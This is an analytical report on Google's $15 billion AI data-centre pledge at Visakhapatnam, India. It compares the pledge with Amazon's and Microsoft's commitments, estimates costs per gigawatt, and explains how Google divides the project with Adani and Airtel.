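# Google's $15 billion AI and data-centre investment in India

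## Google's pledge and its share of the $80 billion

Google's AI hub at Visakhapatnam, in the east coast state of Andhra Pradesh, is a planned complex of data centres served by new power lines and undersea cables. Google announced the project in New Delhi on 14 October 2025 and said it would invest about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030. Google (2025) described the sum as its largest investment in India to date. Google is to develop the site with two partners, the data-centre firm AdaniConneX and the telecoms company Airtel. India's finance and information technology ministers attended the announcement, as did N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh.

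Visakhapatnam, usually shortened to Vizag, is a port on the Bay of Bengal, roughly midway between Chennai and Kolkata, and the largest city in Andhra Pradesh. Until now, Google has worked elsewhere in India, with research and development centres in the inland cities of Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune. India's international undersea cables come ashore mainly around Mumbai and Chennai.

### Gigawatts, crores and pledges

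A data centre is a building full of computers that store information and run programs for people elsewhere. When someone searches the web, plays a YouTube video or asks a chatbot a question, computers in a data centre do the work and send back the result over the network. They run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs a large cooling system, which also uses electricity.

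Electricity is therefore the usual measure of a data centre's size, because the power connection limits how many machines can run at once. Floor area is a poor guide because operators can pack machines loosely or tightly and will replace them every few years. A large data centre might draw 100 megawatts. A gigawatt, or a billion watts, is ten times that, and a site that drew a gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. Google promised "gigawatt-scale" capacity in its announcement, which indicates the order of magnitude but not an exact figure.

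Indian governments and companies usually state large sums in crore. A crore is ten million, and a lakh crore (a lakh is 100,000) is a trillion. Amazon's *AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023) reports that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm, planned to invest Rs 1,05,600 crore in India by 2030. The commas follow the Indian system, so this is 105,600 crore, or 1.056 trillion rupees. Amazon converted it to $12.7 billion, at about 83 rupees to the dollar. Because the exchange rate changes, a project's rupee and dollar figures may no longer match years later, even if the plan is the same.

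Companies use the word "investment" both for money they have spent and for money they say they will spend. Google's $15 billion is a pledge. A press release does not oblige the company to spend that amount, or to spend it by 2030, and Google could slow or shrink the project if demand for AI fell short. Firmer obligations come later, through land deals, construction contracts and agreements with the state, and the actual spending comes after that. A year after the announcement, *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) still described the investment as planned. The first phase is due to open in 2028, and Naidu has named August 15 as the date, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026).

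Amazon's announcements combine past and planned investment in a single figure. The company puts its "cumulative investments" in India from 2010 to 2030 at over $88 billion, and in one place says they "now stand" at that level. But more than half of that amount was still only planned. In Times of Oman's *Global CEOs are lining up to write cheques for India* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had invested $40 billion since 2010 and planned to invest another $48 billion from 2026 to 2030.

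The Vizag pledge is modest for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It is the largest investment Google has ever announced in India, but $15 billion over five years averages $3 billion a year. According to Fortune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (2026), Alphabet was planning in February 2026 to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capital projects that year. An average year at Vizag would take up less than 2% of a budget that size, though construction spending is uneven and the heaviest years could take much more than $3 billion.

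### How the $80 billion adds up

*India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments*, a story by the news agency IANS on 2 July 2026, reported that global technology companies had committed nearly $80 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India over the next few years. Cloud infrastructure means data centres whose computing power the owner rents to other firms over the internet.

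IANS took the total from an analysis by One World Outlook, but did not explain what sort of organisation that is, who carried out the analysis or how. The three companies concerned have all published their own numbers, which are a better source.

Amazon has pledged $48 billion, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Google $15 billion. The total is $80.5 billion, so "nearly $80 billion" is a slight understatement.

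The same three pledges had already made a headline seven months earlier, in IANS's *Amazon, Microsoft, Google bet big on India* of 10 December 2025. They then totalled $67.5 billion, including $35 billion from Amazon. The total has since grown by $13 billion, all of it from Amazon. Jassy announced the increase in New Delhi on 25 June 2026, after meeting the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Google's pledge did not grow, so its share of the total fell from about 22% to about 19%.

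Amazon's new $48 billion figure includes the earlier $35 billion, since the company's cumulative total of $88 billion is correct only if the two overlap in this way. Jassy's wording could mislead because he spoke of going from $35 billion to "an incremental" $48 billion.

### What each company is counting

IANS describes the whole $80.5 billion as money for AI and cloud infrastructure, which is wrong for Amazon's share. Amazon wrote in its Indian announcement that the $48 billion is to expand and support its businesses in the country through 2030. Those businesses include a very large online shop and a video-streaming service. The company was planning more than 20 new warehouses and over 100 delivery stations in India in 2026 alone. Amazon also stated on its global site that the earlier $35 billion covered all its Indian businesses.

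Amazon says it will spend just over $21 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, in its data centres around Mumbai and Hyderabad. That leaves about $27 billion, more than half its pledge, for everything else. Amazon's fresh commitment of $13 billion raised the AI and cloud total to that level, so only about $8 billion of its original $35 billion had been for AI and cloud. IANS mistakenly counts the full $21 billion as part of the "fresh commitment".

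Even the $21 billion is probably not all new. The $12.7 billion that Amazon Web Services pledged in 2023 also ran to 2030, and in December 2025 Amazon (2025) reported that it was "on track" to invest that amount in local cloud and AI infrastructure. Some of that money was presumably still unspent when 2026 began, and the 2026–2030 total probably includes it, though Amazon has not published a reconciliation of the two figures.

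Microsoft's pledge is closer to what IANS describes, though it too covers a mixture of spending. On 9 December 2025 Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years for cloud and AI infrastructure, "skilling and ongoing operations". The company wants to train 20 million Indians in AI skills by 2030. Its operations include a workforce of more than 22,000 people, many of whom work in software development, sales and support. Microsoft did not break the sum down into buildings, training and running costs. The $17.5 billion is separate from a $3 billion pledge made in January 2025, which Microsoft expected to finish spending by the end of 2026. The $80.5 billion excludes that earlier pledge.

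Google's $15 billion pledge has the narrowest purpose of the three, since all of it is for one project. But it includes an undersea cable gateway at Vizag, which neither of the other two companies lists in its pledge.

| Company | Pledge | Years | Average per year | What the pledge covers | AI and cloud part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $48 billion | 2026–2030 | $9.6 billion | All its Indian businesses | Just over $21 billion |
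| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 | $4.4 billion | AI and cloud infrastructure, training, running costs | $17.5 billion at most |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026–2030 | $3 billion | The Vizag hub, including undersea cables | $15 billion |
| Total | $80.5 billion | | | | About $53.5 billion |

Google accounts for about 19% of the $80 billion. If only Amazon's AI and cloud investment is counted, without its warehouses and other businesses, the total drops to roughly $53.5 billion and Google's share rises to about 28%. The second percentage better reflects Google's place among the three companies as a builder of AI infrastructure, because the first also counts Amazon's investment in areas such as parcel delivery.

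The 28% is approximate, and the companies' statements place Google's share only between a quarter and a third. The $53.5 billion total includes all of Microsoft's $17.5 billion, and any part of that spent on salaries and courses would make Google's share of the infrastructure larger. If a fifth of it went that way, to take an illustrative figure, the total would be $50 billion and Google's share 30%. Google's share is smaller when measured per year, because Microsoft plans to spend its money over four years and Google over five. In an average year between 2026 and 2029, Google would put in about 26% of the three companies' AI and cloud money.

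### The companies outside the sum

Both percentages are shares of three companies' plans, not of all planned spending on data centres in India. The IANS total leaves out Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and every Indian firm. It also leaves out AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre operator. A week earlier, IANS had reported in *Global firms double down on India with multi-billion dollar investment commitments* (2026) that AirTrunk planned to invest $30 billion in India by 2030 and build 5 gigawatts of capacity. That is twice Google's pledge, and all of it is for data centres. The same story reports that the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, a pension fund, committed up to Rs 7,000 crore (70 billion rupees, or less than $1 billion) alongside the Indian operator CtrlS Datacenters.

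Including AirTrunk would raise the AI and cloud total to about $83.5 billion and lower Google's share to 18%. However, that total may count some spending twice, because companies such as AirTrunk typically build data centres to lease to big cloud firms. If Microsoft or Amazon rented space from AirTrunk, part of their pledges could go towards paying for the same buildings.

India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a still larger figure in February 2026, when he said he hoped for as much as $200 billion of data-centre investment over the next few years. Roy (2026), who reported this for the Associated Press in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, counted the Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledges towards that figure at their December values. Google's $15 billion would be 7.5% of the total. But the $200 billion is a weaker figure than a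 company's own pledge because it is a hope about a set of plans. It also includes Amazon's whole $35 billion, which again mixes data centres with the rest of Amazon's business.

### Whether Google added money in February 2026

The IANS story of 25 June 2026 also gives the wrong date for Google's five-year, $15 billion plan. It says February 2026, four months after the company announced it. ANI gave the same date in a story that Times of Oman carried the next day. A reader who knew of the October 2025 announcement could easily conclude that Google had made two pledges to India, totalling $30 billion.

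Google made only one $15 billion pledge, and it came before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Roy's article, published on 17 February, the day before Google announced its new cable plans for India, already dated the $15 billion to October. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which the company issued for the government-hosted conference, refers to the $15 billion as an investment it had "recently announced". At the summit, Google presented America-India Connect, a plan for fibre-optic routes between the United States, India and several countries in the southern hemisphere. Brian Quigley, who runs Google Cloud's global network infrastructure, described that plan as "anchored by" the existing five-year investment in *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access* (2026). Fortune also reported that the cable plan built on a previous commitment.

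The mistake can be traced to a headline from India's public broadcaster on 19 February, News On AIR's *Google Announces $15 Billion ‘America-India Connect’ Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026). The headline combined the earlier $15 billion pledge with the new cable project, although the article itself described the cables as part of a $15 billion investment over five years. By June, news agencies were reporting in their lists of recent deals that Google had unveiled the whole plan at the summit. Khaleej Times (2025) had earlier dated all three companies' pledges to December 2025, two months too late for Google's.

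Google's February plans may have included some new money. The company used the phrase "new investments", and its cable plan extended beyond Vizag, with a route from Mumbai to Western Australia that the October announcement had not mentioned. Quigley gave no price for any of the routes and did not say whether all of them fall within the $15 billion. The only new sums that Google specified in its summit announcement were for two international grant competitions of $30 million each, one for governments that want to use AI in public services and one for scientists. Together they equal 0.4% of the Vizag pledge.

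Google has since added to the project. On 1 December 2026, it and the state government announced a logistics centre, a three-year energy programme and a plant in Vizag for assembling racks of AI computers. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) treated them as extensions of the hub Google had already planned.

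## What the $15 billion is meant to build

Google says the $15 billion will help to build data centres able to draw about a gigawatt, new energy sources, an undersea cable gateway and a wider fibre-optic network. The company has not published a breakdown of the sum. Its executives named much the same items, again without prices, when construction began in April 2026 and in interviews later that year.

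Google's wording is firmer on cables than on energy. *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*, a Google blog post that accompanied the announcement, says the investment "includes the construction of a major new international subsea gateway". On energy, Google promised only to work with partners to deliver transmission lines, clean generation and storage. A partner might pay for a solar farm and recover the cost through electricity prices, in which case little of the $15 billion would go into it. Google's responsibility for grid connections is clearer, since the company told the news agency AFP that it "fully funds" the power upgrades its data centres require, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026).

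Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called the $15 billion a "capital investment" at the launch, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $15 Bn in AI Data Centre in Vizag*. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, so if Kurian was using the term strictly, the sum doesn't include salaries or electricity bills.

The project's power capacity is known only approximately. Bikash Koley, who runs Google Cloud's global infrastructure, called it "at its core, a 1-gigawatt-scale campus" in Business Today's *A $15 billion blueprint for a full-stack AI ecosystem* (2026). A partner's statement in Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub* (2026) put it at "nearly 1 GW in a single location". Google told AFP that it does not disclose the power capacity of individual sites. Kurian expects the hub to reach several gigawatts eventually but gave no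 date or price for that, so one gigawatt is the best figure to compare with the $15 billion.

### The $10 billion that the state approved

Andhra Pradesh approved a smaller sum days before Google announced its $15 billion investment. The State Investment Promotion Board (SIPB), which reviews large projects before the cabinet does, cleared the plan on 8 October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster* values the plan at Rs 87,520 crore, or about $10 billion, for one gigawatt on three campuses. The applicant was Raiden Infotech, the Google company that holds the project's state approvals. The cabinet approved the plan on 10 October, four days before Google's announcement.

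The exchange rate does not explain the gap between Google's $15 billion pledge and the Rs 87,520 crore the state approved. The state's figure is exactly $10 billion at 87.52 rupees to the dollar, and would equal $15 billion only at about 58 rupees to the dollar. At 87.52 rupees, Google's pledge comes to roughly Rs 1,31,000 crore, 50% more than the state approved.

The chief minister, Naidu, said that Google had earlier announced $10 billion and then increased it to $15 billion, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025), a Press Trust of India story. He did not say what the extra $5 billion would buy. The plan had probably grown once already. Reuters' *Google to invest $6 billion in southern India data centre, sources say*, an earlier report based on state officials, described a $6 billion plan for a one-gigawatt data centre and its power infrastructure,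 including $2 billion for renewable energy. The planned investment therefore rose from $6 billion to $15 billion while the stated capacity stayed at about a gigawatt.

The extra money may pay for things outside the state's approval. The News Minute's *Google to invest USD 15 billion in Vizag data center* puts the investment in the data centre at $10 billion and Google's planned investment in the region at "up to USD 15 billion". Cables are unlikely to account for the difference, because the $10 billion plan already included three submarine cables, their landing stations and fibre links around the city, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster*. Energy is more likely, because Google featured it prominently in the October announcement, though no source shows that the state's approval excluded it.

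The two sums may also cover different periods. In TelecomTalk's *Google to Invest USD 10 Billion in Andhra Pradesh*, Naidu spoke of nearly $10 billion over three years, while Google's $15 billion covers five. The annual rates are close, at $3.3 billion and $3 billion, so Google might have counted two more years of building. But the state's order gives Rs 87,520 crore as the cumulative investment for more than 1,000 megawatts, built in phases. That sum seems to cover the whole project rather than just its first stage.

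A third possible explanation for the $5 billion gap is that the state may have approved a figure that left out most of the computing equipment. Ten billion dollars would cover the buildings and power equipment for a gigawatt in India, but nowhere near all the chips. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and no source supports it. The Adani Group has also talked of putting in up to $5 billion of its own money, but no source links that to the gap.

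Naidu's account is the best supported, but it does not settle what Google added. The state-approved $10 billion plan and the $15 billion investment cover the same gigawatt of capacity in Visakhapatnam, so adding them to get $25 billion would count it twice. The Week's *Andhra Pradesh and Google plan a phased data centre revolution* (2025) suggested they were separate by describing the state-approved plan as running "in parallel" with the $15 billion. Naidu later said that Google would go beyond $15 billion, according to NiftyTrader's *Google to expand India data hub investment beyond $15 billion, says Naidu*, but Google still gave the figure as $15 billion when it broke ground in April 2026.

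### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity depend mainly on whether they include the computers. An AI data centre needs land, buildings, transformers, backup power and cooling. It also needs servers full of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) and a fast network to connect them. The servers and network usually cost more than everything else combined, and they wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

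*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. A site typically needs about 1.3 gigawatts to supply one gigawatt to its servers, because cooling and other overheads also use electricity, so the cost per gigawatt of total power is around $30 billion. The Press Trust of India describes Vizag's gigawatt as the site's consumption at full operation, so the figure for total power is the fairer comparison.

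Other estimates fall on either side of that. S&P Global (2026) reported capital costs of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt for a data centre that runs AI models rather than training them. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It based this on the cost of one rack of Nvidia machines, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Nvidia's own estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected future, more expensive chips. Digital Citizen reported that data centres using one such newer system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, could cost $47 billion per gigawatt.

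Data centres are cheaper to build in India. *Data centre The blueprint of the digital fortress in India* (2026), by the Indian property consultancy Anarock, gives an average construction cost of about $7 million per megawatt in the first half of 2026, against $11 million worldwide. NBMCW's *India’s Data Centre Capacity to Grow 4x to ~4 GW by 2030* reported that the ratings agency CareEdge had found a similar discount of 30–40% relative to the United States and China. Servers are sold on a world market, so there is no reason to expect the same discount on them.

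| Estimate | Buildings, power and cooling | Computing hardware | Total for 1 GW | What $15 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, server power | $14 billion | $30 billion | $44 billion | 0.34 GW |
| Epoch AI, total power | About $9.5 billion | About $20.5 billion | About $30 billion | 0.5 GW |
| Bernstein | About $15 billion | About $20 billion | $35 billion | 0.43 GW |
| S&P Global | No split | No split | $25–30 billion | 0.5–0.6 GW |
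| Digital Citizen, Nvidia Vera Rubin | No split | No split | $47 billion | 0.32 GW |
| Anarock, India | $7 billion | Not included | $7 billion | 2.1 GW |

The split in the second row assumes the same proportions as the first. Bernstein's split assumes that the whole site costs the same as its racks.

One gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $30 billion with chips, twice Google's pledge. The buildings and power equipment alone would cost $7 billion at Indian prices, so Google could build them for the full gigawatt and have about $8 billion left. Spending all of that on computing hardware at Epoch AI's prices would fill roughly two-fifths of the site. The actual share would be smaller, because the $8 billion would also have to cover cables and energy projects.

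### Whether Google's own chips close the gap

Several of these estimates assume Nvidia chips, which Google can partly avoid because it designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The investment bank Morgan Stanley calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs twice as much with Nvidia's Blackwell chips as with TPUs, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI*. If the Nvidia version costs $30 billion, the TPU version would cost $15 billion, the size of the pledge. Cheaper Indian construction would leave about $2.5 billion of that for cables and energy.

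That result is probably too favourable. The buildings and cooling cost much the same whichever chips go inside, so halving the total would mean cutting the hardware bill by nearly three-quarters, from about $20.5 billion to $5.5 billion. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, suggests that computing without Nvidia might cost at most 25% less. The post is about the price of renting computers over five years, so it applies only loosely to construction. But even with a 25% cut, a gigawatt would still cost $22.5 billion, well above what Google has pledged.

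The total would be higher if Google budgets for the servers separately. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that about 60% of Alphabet's planned capital spending would go on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. At that ratio, a $15 billion budget covering everything would include $9 billion for servers and $6 billion for buildings and networks. If the $15 billion covered only buildings and networks, the matching servers would cost another $22.5 billion, for a total of $37.5 billion. That is well within the range of estimates for a fully equipped gigawatt.

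Google has not said which of these it means. Kurian described the hub as a complete system with TPUs at its base and gave $15 billion as its capital cost, which suggests that the sum includes at least some chips. Google could also fill the buildings gradually. Alexander Smith, who works on Google's Asia-Pacific infrastructure, told the newspaper Business Standard in August that the company aimed to finish all phases within five years, according to Deshmukh's summary of the interview (2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*). That could run into 2031, and servers Google installed after 2030 would fall outside the pledge.

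Other data-centre plans in Vizag have the same ambiguity. ssmb.in (2026), a minor website, lists a 500-megawatt project by Meta and the Indian firm Sify at about $1.8 billion, and a one-gigawatt project by a consortium including Reliance and Brookfield at $11 billion. The first works out to $3.6 billion per gigawatt, only about half of Anarock's average for construction alone, so it can hardly include a full set of AI servers. Google's figure per gigawatt is higher than either, but that is little indication of which company is building more unless all three figures cover the same costs.

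The $15 billion will also not keep such a site running for long once it is full. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that owning and running one gigawatt of Nvidia servers in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware needs replacing after three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

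### The pledge beside Alphabet's budget

Alphabet's capital budget has grown since February, so the average of $3 billion a year that Vizag would take is now a smaller share of it. In July 2026, the company raised its forecast for the year to $195–205 billion, which it confirmed in October. Vizag's yearly average is 1.5% of the midpoint. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter capital spending at $51.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier and equivalent to $15 billion about every 27 days.

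Vizag's share of Alphabet's spending will probably shrink further. Alphabet has indicated that it will spend more in 2027. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the expected figure at $300 billion but does not make clear whether that came from the company. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company would give more details with its fourth-quarter results. At $300 billion, average annual spending at Vizag would be 1% of the budget.

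A cut in Alphabet's overall capital budget is a more plausible threat to the project than the project's own cost. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on capital projects in the third quarter than its businesses brought in, the second such shortfall in a row. It raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares. NewsMeter's *Andhra Cabinet clears projects worth ₹1,27,181 crore* (2025) reports that Andhra Pradesh's cabinet approved the Vizag investment as "fully equity-funded", which should mean that Raiden's owners, not lenders, provide the money. But those owners now rely partly on outside investors to pay for their data centres, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day of the results.

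### What the machines will run

Google plans to use the hub for its own products and to rent computing power to cloud customers. Kurian said Google would serve products including Search, YouTube, Gmail and advertising directly from India for the first time. Smith gave Dhruvaraj a similar list in October 2026, adding Maps, voice and translation services, and Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A nearby data centre reduces delays by shortening the distance each request travels, and Smith cited less buffering on YouTube as one benefit.

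The location also matters to businesses and public bodies that want, or are required, to keep their data in India. Kurian said the hub would store data locally to meet the country's "sovereign AI" requirements. Aryan (2025), in *Google's $15 bn AI hub in Vizag driven by rising India demand*, reported that Matt Renner, another Google Cloud executive, also cited Indian demand for such services. Google has not said how it will divide the capacity between its own products and its customers.

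Smith's main example of a public benefit was Google's work with Aravind Eye Hospital using AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. He said the clinical breakthrough already existed and that local infrastructure now had to grow so that hundreds of hospitals could offer the screening. His other example was Sarvam AI, an Indian company building language technology with Gemma, a set of Google models that others can download and adapt. He said more computing power would help developers make voice tools for India's 22 officially recognised languages.

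Eye screening and voice tools are real uses, but they do not explain why the site needs a gigawatt. Checking a photograph of an eye takes very little computation, and hundreds of hospitals could probably share a tiny fraction of the site. A shortage of cameras, trained staff or follow-up treatment may limit screening more than a shortage of servers. Voice tools could need much more capacity if hundreds of millions of people used them every day, but Search, YouTube, Gemini and large cloud customers are more likely to account for most of the load.

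TPUs are the only type of accelerator that Kurian named for the hub. He said they deliver twice the computing capacity for the same electricity, but the reported remarks do not include what he was comparing them with. Morgan Stanley's comparison instead puts Nvidia's chips up to eight times ahead of custom chips in performance per watt. A gigawatt of TPUs might therefore cost much less than a gigawatt of Nvidia chips but do less work. Google plans to assemble AI hardware in Vizag, but it has not announced which generation of TPU it will install, how many, or whether it will add Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which Alphabet also buys for its data centres.

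It is also unclear how much of the hub Google will use for training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over weeks or months of computation, and the machines can be far from users. Inference, which means running the finished model, happens each time someone asks a question, so distance matters more. Construction Digital's *Google’s Mega AI Hub Build Propelling India’s Tech Growth* describes capacity for both. But nearly all the uses that Google's executives have named are inference or ordinary web services, which benefit most from the advantages they cite, shorter delays and local data storage. Google has not said that it will train any version of Gemini at Vizag.

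## How Google, Adani and Airtel divide the project

Google has split the work with two partners, although the cost estimates above treat the site as if one company were paying for everything. AdaniConneX and Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra will lead construction of the buildings and the infrastructure that connects them, and Google will install its AI systems inside, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub, Launching a National Industrial Ecosystem* (2026). Google's upfront spending therefore depends on who pays for the buildings and on what terms Google uses them.

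### The seven companies

Google's Raiden Infotech has named six notified partners. Three are on the Adani side and three on Airtel's.

| Company | Owner | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Raiden Infotech India | Google | Holds the state approvals and names the partners |
| Adani Infra (India) | Adani Group | Primary notified partner, first in line for the land |
| AdaniConneX India | Joint venture of Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX | Builds data centres |
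| Adani Power India | Adani Group | Notified partner, role not specified |
| Bharti Airtel | Listed telecoms company | Runs the network connections and the cable landing station |
| Nxtra Data | Bharti Airtel and outside investors | Builds data centres |
| Nxtra Vizag | Bharti Airtel | Notified partner, role not specified |

The Adani Group, a conglomerate with ports, airports and power stations, starts new businesses through Adani Enterprises, a listed company. Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX each own half of AdaniConneX, according to Adani Enterprises' *Adani and Google partner to build India’s largest data centre campus* (2025). The venture dates from 2021 and is still small, with just over 55 megawatts of working capacity across several Indian cities, according to Adani Enterprises' *Business Segment Performance Review*. EdgeConneX has more experience, having built and operated over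 80 data centres around the world. AdaniConneX offers "build-to-suit" projects, in which it finds the site and builds a data centre to one customer's requirements. It can also arrange the electricity.

Nxtra runs 14 large data centres and more than 120 small ones close to users, according to Bharti Airtel's *Airtel announces US$1 billion investment in Nxtra led by Alpha Wave Global*. In November 2025, Gopal Vittal, then Airtel's managing director, said that Nxtra would build the data centre and Airtel itself would run the connectivity and the cable station (Jain and Gajra, 2025, *Bharti Airtel arm to build AI hub data centre in Google deal*).

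AdaniConneX says it is leading a one-gigawatt development at Vizag, and Airtel says Nxtra has partnered with Google to build a gigawatt-scale campus there. Both are describing the same gigawatt of capacity, and the companies have not published how they divide it in megawatts.

### How the land passes from the state to the partners

Raiden applied for the project but will not receive the land. Andhra Pradesh's October 2025 order approving the incentives already provided for the land to go to Raiden's notified partners once the competent authority agreed, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22,000 cr as incentives from Andhra* (2025).

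Raiden then asked the state to allot all three sites to Adani Infra as the "primary notified partner", and to let the partners claim the project's incentives alongside Raiden. The cabinet agreed to the land transfer on 28 November, and the state issued the order on 2 December. Business Today's *Andhra Pradesh approves transfer of 480 acres of land* (2025) quotes the order as granting permission for the transfer to Adani Infra. Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* adds that the allotment still depended on completing a survey and handing over possession.

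Raiden planned for Adani Infra, the first recipient, to pass two of the campuses to AdaniConneX and one to Nxtra, or to their affiliates, according to Muttevi (2025), in *Vizag*. Under the state's conditions, the government must approve a partnership before the partner can claim incentives, and the partner must make the required investment. If a partner leaves, Raiden must tell the government and propose a replacement. The state warned that it would act against Raiden over delays without a valid reason.

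By August 2026, special-purpose companies of the Adani Group, one for each campus, held agreements for the land. A special-purpose company carries out a single project and keeps that project's debts separate from the rest of the group. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag* identifies the Rambilli company as Adani's, although Raiden's plan had assigned that campus to Airtel's Nxtra. Airtel may therefore still have been waiting for its land.

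An order of 20 August changed the agreements at Adani Infra's request. It allowed the project companies to borrow abroad and gave them 30 days to fix any breach before the state could begin cancelling the agreements. Lenders usually want terms like these, because they could lose their security if the state took back the site without warning. The order also capped the companies' liability for "enhanced compensation" (payments for the land beyond the original price) at 10% of what they had paid for it. The state would presumably pay anything above the cap.

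### Who will own the buildings

AdaniConneX will probably own the buildings it puts up and charge Google to use them. None of the companies has said so outright, but the land agreements and Adani's account of its finances suggest it. The Adani companies have agreements to buy the land at Tarluvada and Rambilli, and they lease the land at Adavivaram from the state's industrial land agency. A company that holds the site, borrows to build on it and expects a yearly return is acting as a landlord rather than a contractor, which would hand over the building and collect a fee.

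Jugeshinder Singh, the Adani Group's chief financial officer, gave the fullest account of the business in July 2026, in Adani Enterprises' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He put the construction cost at Rs 70–75 crore per megawatt, or about $8–8.6 million at the exchange rate the state used for its approval. That is slightly above Anarock's Indian average for construction alone and far too low to include AI servers. Singh said the final client already has the processors, and he put the return at about 12% a year in dollar terms.

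The length of Google's contract is less clear. Singh said AdaniConneX would like its debt to run for about seven years, against contracts with "reasonable visibility over 10 years". He was describing the data-centre business in general, so ten years is a fair guess at Google's term but is unconfirmed. He told analysts that the overall Google contract was public and on the company's website, but the October 2025 announcement there does not state the rent, the term or who will own the buildings. A few weeks after that announcement, in Adani Enterprises' *Q2 & H1 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Singh had cited confidentiality when an analyst asked what the contract would earn.

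Only part of the arrangement was firm by mid-2026. Singh reported a signed order for 400 megawatts, which he called the part of the Google contract "actually executed", and said other parts would follow. "Executed" here means signed, not built. He also said the order took AdaniConneX's total signed capacity to roughly one gigawatt. That total covers all of India, not just the Vizag project, and includes a 358-megawatt order in Hyderabad, which Adani Enterprises' *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* lists separately from the Google partnership.

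### What the partners will invest

The figure of up to $5 billion from Adani comes from remarks Singh made to reporters on 28 November 2025, the day the cabinet approved the land transfer. Reuters reported them in *India’s Adani seeks up to $5 billion investment in Google data center*, and other outlets followed. Singh spoke of what the Google project "could mean" for Adani, which is weaker than a pledge. Earlier that month, he had told analysts that the two companies still had to agree on how to roll out the project.

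The figure had doubled by the day of the groundbreaking in April 2026, when IANS's *AdaniConneX to build 1 GW AI-ready data centre hub in Visakhapatnam* put the Adani Group's investment at about $10 billion (Rs 83,000 crore) for one gigawatt. The announcement gave no reason for the increase, but the larger sum is consistent with Singh's construction costs, which would come to Rs 70,000–75,000 crore for a full gigawatt. The Vizag investment is part of the $100 billion the group had already pledged for data centres by 2035 in Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), so it should not be added to that total.

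Adani was reluctant to say how much of the $10 billion it would spend each year. Two days after the groundbreaking, an analyst asked Singh how much the company would spend on data centres that year. "I don't want to just give you a number," he replied, according to Adani Enterprises' *Q4 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He expected capital spending of about Rs 40,000 crore across all of Adani Enterprises' businesses. At that rate, the Vizag commitment equals roughly two years of the company's total capital spending.

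The signed 400 megawatts, the part of Adani's $10 billion backed by an order from Google, would cost Rs 28,000–30,000 crore (about $3.2–3.4 billion) to build. Much of that money will be borrowed. On the July call, an analyst asked whether to assume that debt would cover 70–80% of the cost, and Singh answered only that the company was looking at "more traditional infra type funding". Outlook Business' *₹30,000 crore for 400 MW* nevertheless reported that debt would cover that share. Heavy borrowing is hard to reconcile with the state cabinet's description of the investment as "fully equity-funded", which can hardly apply to the buildings if AdaniConneX is paying for them.

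Airtel has given no figure. Vittal said in November 2025 that Nxtra's investment might cause "some bump-up" in Airtel's capital spending, and that it was too early to say more. BasisPoint Insight's *Bharti Airtel Keeps Scoring but Parries Questions on Capex Intensity* (2025) argued that this left investors unable to value the plan.

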